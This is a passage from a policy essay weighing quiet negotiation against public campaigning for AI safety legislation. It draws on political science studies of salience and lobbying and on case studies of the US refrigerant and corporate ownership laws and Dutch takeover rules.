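His compromise is to organize narrow groups. Encode, for example, is a youth organization that campaigned for laws against sexual images of children. Unions could campaign in the same way for workers, and artists for copyright. Such groups can honestly claim to speak for their members, and a scandal in one is less likely to hurt organizations that work on catastrophic risk.

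### Radicals and the reputation of experts

Most people know little about AI safety, so a protest may be the first thing they associate with it. Leicht expects opponents to blame every policy group for whatever the most extreme protesters do, especially if the same donors fund both. He accepts that a movement's radicals can help its moderates (a positive "radical flank effect"), as they sometimes do in environmental politics, but he thinks this happens only when people can easily tell the two apart.

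*Press Play To Continue* adds another condition, that there must be moderates who want a milder version of the same thing. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centers in March 2026, moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the idea rather than offering a milder one. They were reacting within hours to one bill, so this is weak evidence about what moderates will propose a year or two later.

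Transformer describes two cases relevant to the danger of seeking attention. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would want to shut the race down. In April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack.

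An article in Transformer draws the opposite lesson from Leicht's. It suggests that safety advocates frightened people before giving them anything useful to do, and that political organizing is a better outlet for anger. Climate activists have warned of disaster for decades without causing the violence one might expect. The article may be right about violence, but it doesn't answer Leicht's point about reputation, since PauseAI's name was linked to the firebombing even though the group forbids illegal acts.

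### When Leicht would go public

Leicht makes an exception for issues that can't advance without public attention. If AI destroys many jobs, for example, advocates of large-scale redistribution will need voters' support, because too many powerful people would lose too much to agree to it quietly. He makes a similar exception for issues that will become prominent whatever anyone does. For these, he recommends drafting good policies early and getting politicians used to them, so that they have sensible options when they come under pressure to act. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire says he thinks time to design policy beforehand is running out. He predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, although it did not appear in Gallup's latest list of voters' top problems.

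Leicht also thinks that attention helps much more with blocking laws than with writing them. The coalition against the federal moratorium included Nashville musicians worried about copying and listeners of Steve Bannon's *War Room* worried about doom. They could work together because they only had to agree to oppose the proposal. The question now is what Congress should do instead, and the same groups agree on little.

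Leicht's own program for frontier safety has three steps. Governments would first require transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, and hire people who can use the information. They would then build up a closely supervised market of independent auditors. The auditors' findings would eventually show which narrower rules are necessary. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that he never says what happens if an audit finds a model too dangerous to build.

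Leicht has since become less patient. In *Locked Down*, an essay from the summer of 2026, he warns that security agencies are gaining control over AI through informal pressure on companies. He wants Congress to pass a minimal law soon, and backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Democratic and one Republican representative. He admits that a slower bill might be better. So he will accept a less precise law to get one sooner, as his critics have been urging, but he would still negotiate it quietly.

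### Whether companies can block a quiet bill

Advocates of a public campaign object that companies win quiet negotiations, which matches Culpepper's theory. Keeping a bill out of the news hides it from voters but not from lobbyists. McCoy argues in Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion, and need allies who can bring votes.

Leicht's early essay partly supports them. Leicht wrote that a bill can pass through Secret Congress only if it is cheap, because a costly bill gives one party a reason to publicize and attack it. Many safety demands are costly. By this argument, the quiet route can work for modest rules but mostly not for the ones that would cost companies the most.

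Leicht later replied that AI differs from tobacco, where small charities faced a rich industry, because AI safety groups now have money, expertise and contacts in Washington. More importantly, he argues, companies can see that public anger is growing. This gives them a reason to deal with the moderates, since refusing a reasonable compromise now may lead to a much harsher law later. He would use the prospect of populism to get an agreement before it arrives.

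This is a form of outside pressure, and it depends on people who ignore his advice. Companies will only fear a public backlash if they think one is likely, and the organizers he criticizes help make it likely. He can answer that anger at AI will grow by itself, as he expects, so advocates can threaten companies with a backlash without organizing anyone. But if the anger fades, advocates who have organized nobody will have no credible backlash to threaten.

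Other advocates argue that governments lack the political will to act. They say governments already know of useful measures, such as incident reporting and testing by outsiders, but haven't adopted most of them. In their view, another paper on the ideal rule would change little, and an accident won't be enough unless officials already understand what it means. This is a good argument for spending more on persuasion and less on research, but it doesn't settle whom to persuade, since an advocate could spend years explaining AI risk to a few hundred officials without any voter hearing about it.

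Finally, organizers argue that a broad base of supporters protects a law after it passes. Legislators would be less willing to repeal a rule if they would lose votes for it. Colorado had the first comprehensive state law on AI, but legislators later removed its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its impact assessments, after more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked against it, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*. The case shows that a law can be weakened even when it isn't obscure, but not that a movement would have saved it. Supporters would also have to notice a threat to the law before they could oppose it.

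### Campaigns about extinction, jobs, children or corporate power

People who want a public campaign disagree about its subject, and some want to talk about extinction directly. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that the public will demand an international pause, rather than a domestic one, only if people understand that AI could replace humanity. If this is right, a campaign that avoids the subject would produce the second-best law Leicht fears.

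These campaigns have been small so far. Transformer reports that a march on Anthropic's offices in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. One of its demands, that companies commit to pausing if everyone else does, is reasonable but makes a poor slogan.

McCoy would lead with jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls these symptoms of one disease, the unaccountable power of a few investors and executives. Sherman is mainly worried about extinction but thinks advocates have to reach that subject by "side roads". He imagines a family in Ohio where the father worries about AI at work, the teenager spends hours with a chatbot and a company is building a data center behind the school. Each family member has a reason to listen that doesn't involve superintelligence.

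A campaign's subject affects which laws people will ask for. A campaign about data centers leads to limits on construction, and one about children leads to rules for chatbots. Neither has much to do with how a company tests a frontier model. A campaign about corporate power is more relevant, since people who distrust AI companies can easily see why those companies should have to disclose accidents. Leicht worries that moderate politicians will adopt the popular message about jobs and drop catastrophic risk. Transformer responds that people in surveys already rank extinction near the bottom of their concerns about AI, so the issue may need a coalition to reach the agenda.

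### The democratic objection

If AI could change or end everyone's life, it seems wrong for a few experts and companies to settle the rules while the public isn't looking. Leicht says this concern keeps him up at night. He answers that voters elect representatives to work on hard problems and then judge the results. He would let officials work with little public attention until at least the next presidential election, after which the public could deliberate on what they had done.

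This is an ordinary view of representative government, and few people would object to it on most technical subjects. But Leicht goes much further by suggesting that industry and safety groups could coordinate their political spending to keep politicians from raising the issue. If a candidate wants to campaign on frontier AI and donors from both sides pay to change the subject, voters lose a choice. They also can't easily judge the record afterward if much of it is confidential, as California's incident reports are.

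Secrecy can also weaken the experts' position. Transformer describes a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts in which insularity was one of the two biggest complaints about the field. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI risk and grew up in India, asks how a solution can benefit people like him if they had no voice in it.

Leicht can partly reply with his first premise. If voters are actually angry about rents or the president, a law that results from their anger may not reflect any view they hold about AI. A public fight would involve more people, but they might not be deciding a question about AI. That is a stronger reason to doubt that the fight would be very democratic than to pay to prevent it.

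### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers only to show what the two sides disagree about. An advocate wants a rule worth +6 on some scale of public benefit. If she works quietly, the rule has a 30 percent chance of passing. If she runs a public campaign, there is a 50 percent chance that some rule passes. A rule that passes this way has a 50 percent chance of being the one she wanted, a 25 percent chance of being useless, and a 25 percent chance of doing harm worth −4.

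| Route | Result | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Good rule | 30% | +6 | 1.8 |
| Quiet | Nothing | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Public | Good rule | 25% | +6 | 1.5 |
| Public | Useless rule | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Public | Harmful rule | 12.5% | −4 | −0.5 |
| Public | Nothing | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The quiet route is worth 1.8 on average and the public route 1.0, so she should stay quiet, even though a public campaign is more likely to pass a law. Now let *q* be the chance that the quiet bill passes. The public route is better when

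$$6q < 1.0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 17\%.$$

Leicht and his critics could agree about everything in the table except *q* and still choose differently. He might put *q* at 30 percent if he thinks companies will accept a compromise, while an organizer who thinks they will kill any bill voters don't know about might put it at 5 percent. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether industry can block quiet bills.

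Companies can also weaken a bill instead of blocking it. If they negotiate the rule's value down from 6 to 3, the quiet route is worth only 0.9, and the public route is better even with *q* at 30 percent. For a rule like incident reporting, where a bad version is useless but not harmful, the −4 becomes 0. The public route is then worth 1.5, which makes it better whenever *q* is below 25 percent.

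She could also try quietly first and go public only if that fails. This is worth 1.8 plus 70 percent of 1.0, or 2.5, which is better than either route alone. But it assumes that the failed negotiation leaves her no worse off and that there is still time for a campaign. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* says there isn't, and that advocates have already wasted three years on weak requests.

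## Statistical studies of attention, lobbying and lawmaking

An advocate choosing between a quiet route and a public one has to estimate how likely a bill is to pass on each. Studies that compare many past issues are a better guide than a list of famous victories, which leaves out bills that got little attention. But researchers can't run an experiment that publicizes some bills and keeps others obscure, so even the best comparisons are hard to interpret.

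### What happened to 98 issues in Washington

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, randomly sampled the issues American lobbyists were working on. They picked organizations from federal disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each to name their most recent federal issue. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to what Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, paid for Pap smears. The researchers followed each issue for about four years.

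The study's salience index combined newspaper stories, television reports, floor speeches and other activity. Attention was extremely uneven. Only eight issues had more than 100 newspaper articles, while one, health coverage for the uninsured, had over 2,000. Most lobbying therefore gets little attention, whether or not the lobbyists want it, and many of those who sought change complained that they couldn't get anyone to take an interest.

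After two years, policy hadn't changed at all on 68 of the issues, and after four years it still hadn't on 58. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. Sorting the four-year outcomes by salience gives this:

| Salience | Issues | No change | Modest change | Significant change | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 20 | 2 | 7 | 31% |
| Moderate | 35 | 23 | 6 | 6 | 34% |
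| High | 27 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 56% |
| Very high | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 57% |

The last column rises from top to bottom, whereas it should fall if attention usually killed legislation. With so few issues, chance could produce differences this large (p = 0.15). The correlation between the salience index and policy change was 0.11, which means that salience accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in outcomes. This is poor evidence that publicity helps, but it counts against the view that publicity usually kills legislation. "Change" here also includes changes that business wanted, so the table doesn't show whose proposals succeeded.

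The president's position mattered much more. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that people defending an existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was. People seeking change had a 24 percent chance of getting it, or 6 percent if the administration defended the existing policy.

This complicates the lesson that Yglesias and Bazelon drew from Frances Lee, who argued that presidents deepen party divisions on the issues they champion. A president may turn the other party against a bill and still bring it more support than it loses. Part of the gap is probably because presidents choose fights they expect to win. Still, an advocate who avoids the White House to keep a bill bipartisan may be giving up her most useful ally. Strongly partisan issues in the sample averaged 7.5 television stories,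 compared with 0.9 for nonpartisan ones. Policy changed on 39 percent of the strongly partisan issues and 50 percent of the nonpartisan ones, a difference that could also be due to chance.

One of the 98 issues resembles the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws. In the late 1990s, Congress came close to permanently banning taxes on internet sales while few people were paying attention. Then traditional retailers mobilized, along with state and county governments that stood to lose revenue, and Congress passed only a temporary moratorium. This fits Schattschneider's account of a losing side widening the conflict, although the newcomers were organized groups with money at stake rather than ordinary voters.

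### Laws that both parties supported

Congress also passes laws with more bipartisan support than its reputation suggests. In *Congress as Problem Solver*, Curry and Lee (2026) calculated that over the past 50 years the average new law had the support of 77 senators and 78 percent of the House. For the laws that the political scientist David Mayhew lists as important, the figures were 77 percent of the Senate and 70 percent of the House.

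These averages include only bills that became law, so they don't show that attention is harmless. If publicity had caused half of all famous bills to fail, the averages would leave those bills out. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and one party rarely holds that many seats, so the bills that pass will mostly be bipartisan.

Curry and Lee have more useful evidence on bills that the parties cared about. From leaders' opening speeches and the bill numbers reserved for their priorities, they listed 312 things that majority parties set out to do between 1985 and 2024. Congress enacted 152 of them, in four ways:

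- In 54 percent of the successes, the majority started with a partisan proposal and backed down on its contentious parts.
- In 33 percent, it sought broad support from the start.
- In 8 percent, it traded its priorities for some of the minority's.
- In 14 percent, it passed what it wanted without significant concessions.

The figures add up to more than 100 because some bills took more than one path. A party's announced priorities are usually well known, so Congress can evidently pass visible bills with votes from both parties, but it most often does so by removing whatever the other party objects to. If an AI bill became a party priority, its advocates might get a law but lose the clauses that made the bill worth passing.

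Passing a law with one party's votes can also provoke efforts to repeal it. Curry and Lee count seven major cases since 2009, all when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers, and say that at least half of them led to sustained efforts at repeal. In 2022, for example, Democrats created clean-energy tax credits, and companies made investments that relied on them. Three years later, Republicans passed a law to end or phase out many of the credits. These cases are some evidence that bipartisan laws last longer, though laws passed on party lines are usually more controversial to begin with.

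The best-known counterexample to Secret Congress is the 2021 infrastructure law, which funded transportation, broadband and the electric grid. Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* points out that the bill got heavy media coverage and still passed the Senate with a bipartisan majority. The Republicans who voted for it gave a Democratic president a very visible success, which they should have avoided according to the theory.

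This shows that a famous bill can pass with votes from both parties, which Yglesias and Bazelon don't deny. But a single law can't show how many votes the publicity gained or lost. Infrastructure is also unusually easy to agree on, since legislators from either party can point to a new road or faster internet at home. Few could point to anything similar after voting for an AI incident-reporting rule, because its main benefit would be accidents that didn't happen.

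### Why quiet bills might pass anyway

Brown Political Review also makes the more basic objection to Secret Congress that the causation could run the other way. When legislators of both parties already agree on a bill, there is no fight and so little to report. One of Yglesias and Bazelon's examples is a law that paid for improvements to water systems, and more coverage seems unlikely to have set the parties against each other over clean drinking water. Conflict over a bill, however, both makes it hard to pass and attracts reporters. Bills that get little coverage would therefore pass more often than famous ones even if attention had no effect.

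A second bias works in the opposite direction, making attention look more helpful than it is. Baumgartner and colleagues note that journalists and officials may pay more attention to an issue because policy is about to change. Four of their most prominent issues ended in significant change, and three of those were major presidential initiatives, which would have been news anyway. The two biases could roughly cancel out, so the weak correlation in the study's sample doesn't establish that attention has no effect.

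Hopeless bills cause another problem. Legislators often introduce bills that they know will fail, to show voters where they stand. Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron (2021), in *Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling*, built a model of why they bother. Let *ζ* be the chance that a voter notices what her representative does on an issue, and *F* the chance that she reelects him if she sees him fight for her side. Compared with doing nothing, the hopeless bills raise his chance of reelection by

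$$\zeta\,(2F - 1).$$

If *F* is 0.7, he gains 4 percentage points on an obscure issue she has a 10 percent chance of noticing, and 32 points on a famous one she has an 80 percent chance of noticing. The model therefore predicts that legislators will introduce more hopeless bills on salient subjects. Gibbs and colleagues examined 1,007 bills introduced in Congress between 2007 and 2016 and found that members did introduce more hopeless bills on topics that were salient in their own districts. Bills with a real chance of passing didn't follow this pattern.

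Suppose that legislators write ten serious bills on an obscure subject and ten on a famous one, and four of each pass. They also introduce 30 hopeless bills on the famous subject. The pass rate is then 40 percent for the obscure subject and 10 percent for the famous one, although attention hasn't hurt any serious bill. Few AI bills in Congress become law, but that alone doesn't show that attention hurts their chances.

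Experiments avoid these problems by varying what people see, but they measure effects on individuals' opinions rather than on laws. To learn how attention affects legislators, a researcher needs something that changes how closely the public is watching but is unrelated to the bill.

### Whether attention weakens companies' influence

Natural disasters push politics out of the news at times that have little to do with what Congress is voting on. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, used such distractions to study 666 votes in the House of Representatives from 2005 to 2018. The more money representatives had received from interest groups that opposed their constituents' position, the more likely they were to vote against their constituents. This link was significantly stronger when disasters and similar events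 dominated the news. Balles and colleagues attribute most of the effect to short-term opportunism by representatives rather than to controversial votes being scheduled for busy news days.

This finding is the strongest statistical support for Culpepper's view that business loses power as salience rises, because an earthquake doesn't make a bill more or less controversial. But it concerns short dips in attention to politics in general, whereas an advocate's campaign would try to raise attention to one bill for months, which would give the bill's opponents time to respond.

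Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, report that richer groups have more influence on EU policy, but that this advantage disappears on issues that are highly prominent in the news. Stevens, in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, reports that citizen groups have more influence than business over which issues the EU takes up, and that their lead is clearest when they attract media attention.

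The exception is climate policy, on which hundreds of thousands of Europeans have marched. *Affluence, congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy* covers six issues and draws on surveys of lobbyists and on 737 statements in eight news outlets. Richer groups were still more likely to get what they wanted, as were groups with public opinion on their side. Six issues are too few to settle much, but the results suggest that companies keep some of the advantage money gives them even when the public is paying attention.

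Baumgartner and colleagues found that money hardly affected which side won, which seems to contradict the findings above. They compared the sides on each issue by campaign contributions, lobbying budgets and other resources. The side with more of a given resource won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the resource. One reason is that rich and poor groups often work together. The protest group ACT UP had no lobbyists, but it had many allies, including President Clinton, in the campaign against the pharmaceutical industry for cheaper AIDS drugs in Africa. After Congress dropped the policy, Clinton put it in place by executive order. Another reason is that a strong side tends to provoke its rivals into organizing.

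The coin-toss result should give AI safety advocates little reassurance. Existing policy already reflects past lobbying, so a company that wins no new favors may be content with what it has. It was also rare for one side to have far more resources than the other, which happened on only 19 of the 98 issues. The richer side was defending existing policy on seven of those 19, and it won six. In most places, existing policy on frontier AI includes no binding rule, so companies that oppose regulation start in the stronger position.

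Lobbyists can also influence what goes into a law that passes. *Frankenstein's bills* (Kellogg 2026), an Oxford thesis, tests whether legislators hide favors to organized interests in sections that voters are unlikely to read. Kellogg collected 567,067 French, American and EU laws, divided them into about 1.08 million sections and scored each section from 0 to 1 by how much its vocabulary differed from the law's title. In a European fertilizer law, for instance, a requirement about Norwegian and Icelandic translations scored high. Kellogg measured salience using party manifestos and surveys that asked people to name the most important problem, and measured lobbying using spending by industry.

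This table gives the rise in a section's score that goes with one standard deviation more lobbying:

| Salience of the section's subject | Rise in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low (one standard deviation below average) | 0.020 | 0.011 to 0.030 |
| Average | 0.012 | 0.002 to 0.023 |
| High (one standard deviation above average) | 0.005 | −0.007 to 0.016 |
| Very high (95th percentile) | −0.003 | −0.016 to 0.010 |

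More lobbying is associated with more off-topic sections on obscure subjects, but on salient subjects the link is too weak to distinguish from zero. Kellogg cites the provision against state AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill as a current example of the tactic. The provision is a better example of how the tactic fails, because the Senate removed it after opponents publicized it.

The results fit Culpepper's theory, but they are fragile. The effects are small, and the whole model explains less than 1 percent of the variation within each country or union. The lobbying figures don't cover France, and those for the EU are averages from 2020 to 2025, a period mostly later than the laws. When Kellogg compares whole laws instead of sections, salience no longer weakens the link with lobbying. Legislators may also add unrelated sections simply to win each other's votes, and such sections were more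 common under divided government. The study of House votes deserves more weight because it uses variation in attention that lobbyists and legislators didn't control.

### Rules that depend on a few words

None of these researchers measured how strict a technical safety rule was. Baumgartner and colleagues classified the outcome of each issue as no change, modest change or significant change. California's incident-reporting duty would probably be classified the same way whether or not it covered thefts of model weights that hadn't yet hurt anyone. Balles and colleagues studied votes, which happen after most of the drafting is over. Kellogg studied text, but with a scoring method that picks out off-topic sections. If a lobbyist got the words "death or bodily injury" into an AI law's definition of an incident, the section would still be about AI incidents, so its score would barely change.

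The Washington sample also underrepresents the people who negotiate such definitions. It came from registered lobbyists, and many lawyers and engineers who deal with regulators for companies don't have to register. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted issues that only an agency handles.

Several of the 98 issues involved technical safety rules, and not all of the rules lasted. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the sulfur allowed in gasoline by 90 percent, after a report showed that this would reduce harmful emissions more than alternatives such as redesigning engines. Carmakers sided with environmentalists against the oil refiners, and the next administration extended the rule to diesel. Congress also ordered rules to prevent needle injuries in hospitals, with no votes against, and nobody tried to repeal the law. In 2001, however, Republicans in Congress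 repealed new ergonomics rules meant to reduce injuries at work, which unions had supported and many business groups had opposed. A new Republican president signed the repeal.

These cases are a poor test of the effect of attention, because the strength of the evidence and of the opposition could explain all three results. The sulfur rule is the most useful precedent for advocates of AI regulation. Refiners fought it with the help of western governors and lost, partly because another large industry wanted the rule. Advocates of an incident-reporting rule might find similar allies among companies that buy AI models and want to know when the models fail.

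Researchers could test Culpepper's prediction about content directly by following many bills from draft to draft and recording which clauses companies opposed, how much coverage each bill had at the time and which clauses survived. They would still have to separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of whatever made the bill newsworthy.

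## Laws and rules made with little public attention

Published accounts of three quiet cases are detailed enough to show who bargained and what each side got. One involves Dutch rules on corporate takeovers. The other two are laws that the US Congress passed in December 2020, one on refrigerants and one on company ownership. Slow Boring lists both as products of Secret Congress. Six years later, the refrigerant law is mostly intact, but the Treasury has exempted almost every company from the ownership law.

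### A committee whose advice companies ignored

In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Dutch managers had strong defenses against this in the 1990s. Large investors and the Liberal Party, which was in government from 1994 to 2006, wanted to weaken those defenses. But Culpepper (2010) reports in *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition* that a well-organized managers' lobby consistently defeated the reformers.

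In 1997 an expert group called the Peters Committee wrote a voluntary code of best practice for Dutch companies. According to *Quiet politics*, a former chief executive chaired the committee, which included representatives of an association of listed companies, the pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange, but not of the unions. The committee made forty recommendations, and companies essentially ignored them.

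Scholars of corporate finance treat the committee as a textbook example of failed self-regulation. Culpepper thinks it served the managers well, because they kept their takeover defenses, which was what they most wanted. On the four outcomes, no binding rule passed, the code's content hardly mattered, the old defenses lasted, and the managers blocked a reform they disliked.

The Dutch had debated takeover defenses in public earlier in the decade, so the subject wasn't completely obscure. Culpepper's explanation is still more convincing than one based on which party governed. In all four countries he studied, the managers of large firms got the rules they favored, and the rules differed because the managers wanted different things. The danger for AI advocates is that they join a committee that writes a sensible safety code with no penalty for ignoring it, and politicians can then cite the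 code as a reason to wait.

### Manufacturers who wanted a chemical phased out

Many refrigerators and air conditioners use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies adopted to replace chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. HFCs trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. In 2016, governments agreed to phase them down in a treaty called the Kigali Amendment, but President Trump didn't send it to the Senate for approval. In 2017, a federal court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) couldn't use its existing powers to make companies replace HFCs, and only Congress could give it that power.

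American manufacturers wanted an HFC phase-down because some of them made the replacements. A fact sheet from the office of Rep. Tonko, a Democratic sponsor in the House, cited a study predicting 33,000 new manufacturing jobs and 25 percent more exports. States had also begun passing their own HFC limits, which ACHR News' *Congress Approves HFC Phasedown Plan in Omnibus Bill* describes as a looming planning disaster for equipment makers. These state laws put outside pressure on the industry to support a federal phase-down, because a single schedule would be easier to follow.

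Senators John Kennedy, a Republican, and Tom Carper, a Democrat, introduced the bill in November 2019. It eventually had 34 cosponsors, half from each party. In March 2020 Kennedy and Carper tried to attach it to an energy bill on the Senate floor. John Barrasso, the Republican chairman of the environment committee, objected that it did too little to preempt state laws. Kennedy then blocked votes on other amendments, and the Senate's leaders withdrew the energy bill.

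According to E&E News, two business groups that usually fight EPA regulation, the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce, then helped broker a deal. Because of the pandemic, the committee collected written comments instead of holding an ordinary hearing. Some came from industries that needed small amounts of HFCs for special purposes and feared losing their supply. Staff for Barrasso and Carper followed up with them over the summer. AHRI's *Summary Barrasso-Carper-Kennedy Amendment* (2020), by the equipment makers' trade association, sets out the September agreement:

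- Environmentalists kept the core of the bill, an 85 percent cut in HFC production and consumption over 15 years, along with the EPA's power to restrict HFCs in particular industries.
- Six uses got a guaranteed share of the shrinking supply, among them asthma inhalers, semiconductor etching and defense sprays. Companies in Barrasso's home state of Wyoming make bear spray.
- The EPA could speed up the schedule only if someone petitioned for it, and not before 2025.
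- States lost the power to regulate the six uses for five years, with a possible extension of five more.

AHRI calls the changes "generally minor", but the limit on speeding up the schedule had a real effect. The EPA can lower the cap to keep companies from reversing their reductions, but it can't force them to reduce faster. If the schedule allows 30 percent of the baseline and the market has fallen to 25 percent, the EPA can lower the cap only to 25 percent.

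Rachel Jones, who worked on the deal for the manufacturers' association, told E&E News that negotiating away from cameras took pressure off lawmakers and made compromise easier. She may be right, but she had helped run the process she was praising. The agreement also gave the objectors much of what they had asked for, which might have satisfied them even if the talks had been public. An official at the Chamber offered a simpler explanation for the March failure, saying the sponsors should have won over Barrasso years earlier.

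The law passed, and it was strong for a deal that industry helped write. Heating and cooling contractors wanted federal law to override state rules on their equipment, but they didn't get that. This counts somewhat against Culpepper's prediction that business gets the details it wants when few people are watching, although the industry was divided and its larger members got the national schedule they wanted.

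### How the refrigerant law stands in 2026

The phase-down itself has lasted. The EPA still issues a limited number of allowances to make or import HFCs, and a federal appeals court upheld its allowance program in August 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*. The Senate ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

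The rules that Congress left to the EPA have done worse. In 2023 the agency set limits on how strongly the refrigerants in new equipment could warm the climate, relative to carbon dioxide. It loosened those limits in May 2026, as described in EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). For new supermarket systems, for example, the limit rose from 150 or 300 to 1,400 until 2032. The agency says it is still meeting every requirement in the statute and that the old deadlines would have raised costs for consumers.

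Trade associations for distributors and contractors, including PHCC, announced a court challenge five weeks later. They argue that the new rule raises demand for HFCs while the law keeps cutting supply, and they cite the EPA's own projection that refrigerant prices will rise 12 to 24 percent by 2029 (PHCC, 2026). They support the part of the rule that lets contractors install leftover air conditioners, so they are defending their own plans rather than the climate. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, filed its own challenge in July.

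### Twelve years of work on company ownership

Criminals can hide money in shell companies, which exist on paper but do little business. The Corporate Transparency Act requires companies to tell the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, who their "beneficial owners" are, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25 percent of it. Police can consult FinCEN's register, and so can banks if the customer agrees, but the public can't.

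Senators Carl Levin, Norm Coleman and Barack Obama introduced an early version in 2008. The FACT Coalition, an alliance of anticorruption and tax groups founded in 2011, led the campaign. At first its support came mainly from progressives. From 2016, with Republicans in control of Congress and then the White House, the coalition turned to conservative groups, mostly through direct lobbying and education. It won over, or at least neutralized, the Fraternal Order of Police, the National Association of Realtors, the Chamber of Commerce and Trump's Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin. This account comes from the Transparency and Accountability Initiative (2021), whose members include foundations that funded the campaign, so it may give the coalition too much credit.

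Global Anticorruption Blog's *A Few Thoughts on the Passage of the U.S. Corporate Transparency Act* (2021) explains why different groups supported the law. Banks already had to check who their customers were, and a government register would make that easier. Religious groups were concerned about human trafficking, and conservatives about foreign adversaries. The American Bar Association opposed the bill, partly because it would have made people who file company registrations, including lawyers, report suspicious activity. The association stopped campaigning after the sponsors dropped that duty, though criticism from its own members may also have contributed. The final law also exempted a long list of organizations.

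The problem the bill addressed got wide publicity, but the bill itself stayed obscure. The Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore companies, made news around the world in 2016, and the television program *60 Minutes* aired an undercover investigation of New York lawyers. Yet when the bill passed, Morris Pearl, who chaired a group of wealthy supporters, complained that "hardly anyone knows about it" (Pearl (2020), in *Congress just passed the most important anti-corruption reform in decades*). AI advocates could likewise try publicizing an incident while negotiating the text of a reporting rule in private.

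The House first passed the measure as a standalone bill in October 2019, by 249 votes to 173, with only 25 Republicans in favor. It passed the measure again in December 2020 as part of the annual defense bill, by 335 to 78. Most of the extra votes were probably for the defense bill, so the later margin is poor evidence that members agreed about company ownership. Trump vetoed the defense bill over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him.

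### How the Treasury undid most of the ownership law

On March 2, 2025, the Treasury announced it wouldn't enforce the law against American companies or citizens, and later that month FinCEN exempted all domestic companies. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds that FinCEN will delete what Americans have already reported. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

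Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued over the exemption in October 2026. They say that it covers more than 99.9 percent of the companies that originally had to report, and that the executive branch "cannot repeal a law by rulemaking" (complaint quoted in Singh, *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*, 2026). The Treasury replies that the statute lets its secretary exempt classes of companies. The exemption remains in force for now, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026).

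The law's opponents had a serious complaint about its cost. *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*, from the West Virginia Attorney General's Office, cites estimates that the law covered 32.6 million small businesses and would cost them nearly $30 billion in its first two years. Passing the law quietly evidently didn't keep the subject out of partisan politics for long. The states now suing to restore it are mostly led by Democrats, while more than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court in June to hear a challenge to it, which the Court declined to do in October.

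The ownership law passed after its sponsors weakened it to a version they could still accept, but domestic companies are now exempt. The law's supporters have not blocked the exemption, though that could change if the states win.

### Passage inside a larger bill

Both American laws passed as part of larger bills that Congress was almost certain to enact. The refrigerant law was in a 5,593-page year-end spending bill, and the ownership law was in the annual defense bill, which Congress had passed every year for six decades. Pandemic provisions later passed the same way, in a 2022 spending bill. Members vote once on the whole package, so a senator who wants to stop one technical provision has to vote against funding the government or the military. Trump had called climate change a hoax, but he signed the spending bill that included the refrigerant law.

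The sponsors still had to get their provision into the package, which usually requires the consent of party leaders and the relevant committee chairs. Barrasso, for example, was able to block the HFC bill in March and help pass it in December. The choice of bill also matters. The energy bill was a poor choice because Congress did not have to pass it, and it failed over the HFC dispute.

Voters also have little chance to object to a measure passed inside a larger bill. Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposed the phase-down, said lawmakers must be hoping that Americans celebrating the holidays wouldn't notice it, according to Scientific American's *Congress Passes Major Climate Legislation in Year-End Omnibus* (2020). Opponents of AI regulation can use the same method, and tried to in 2025 with a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

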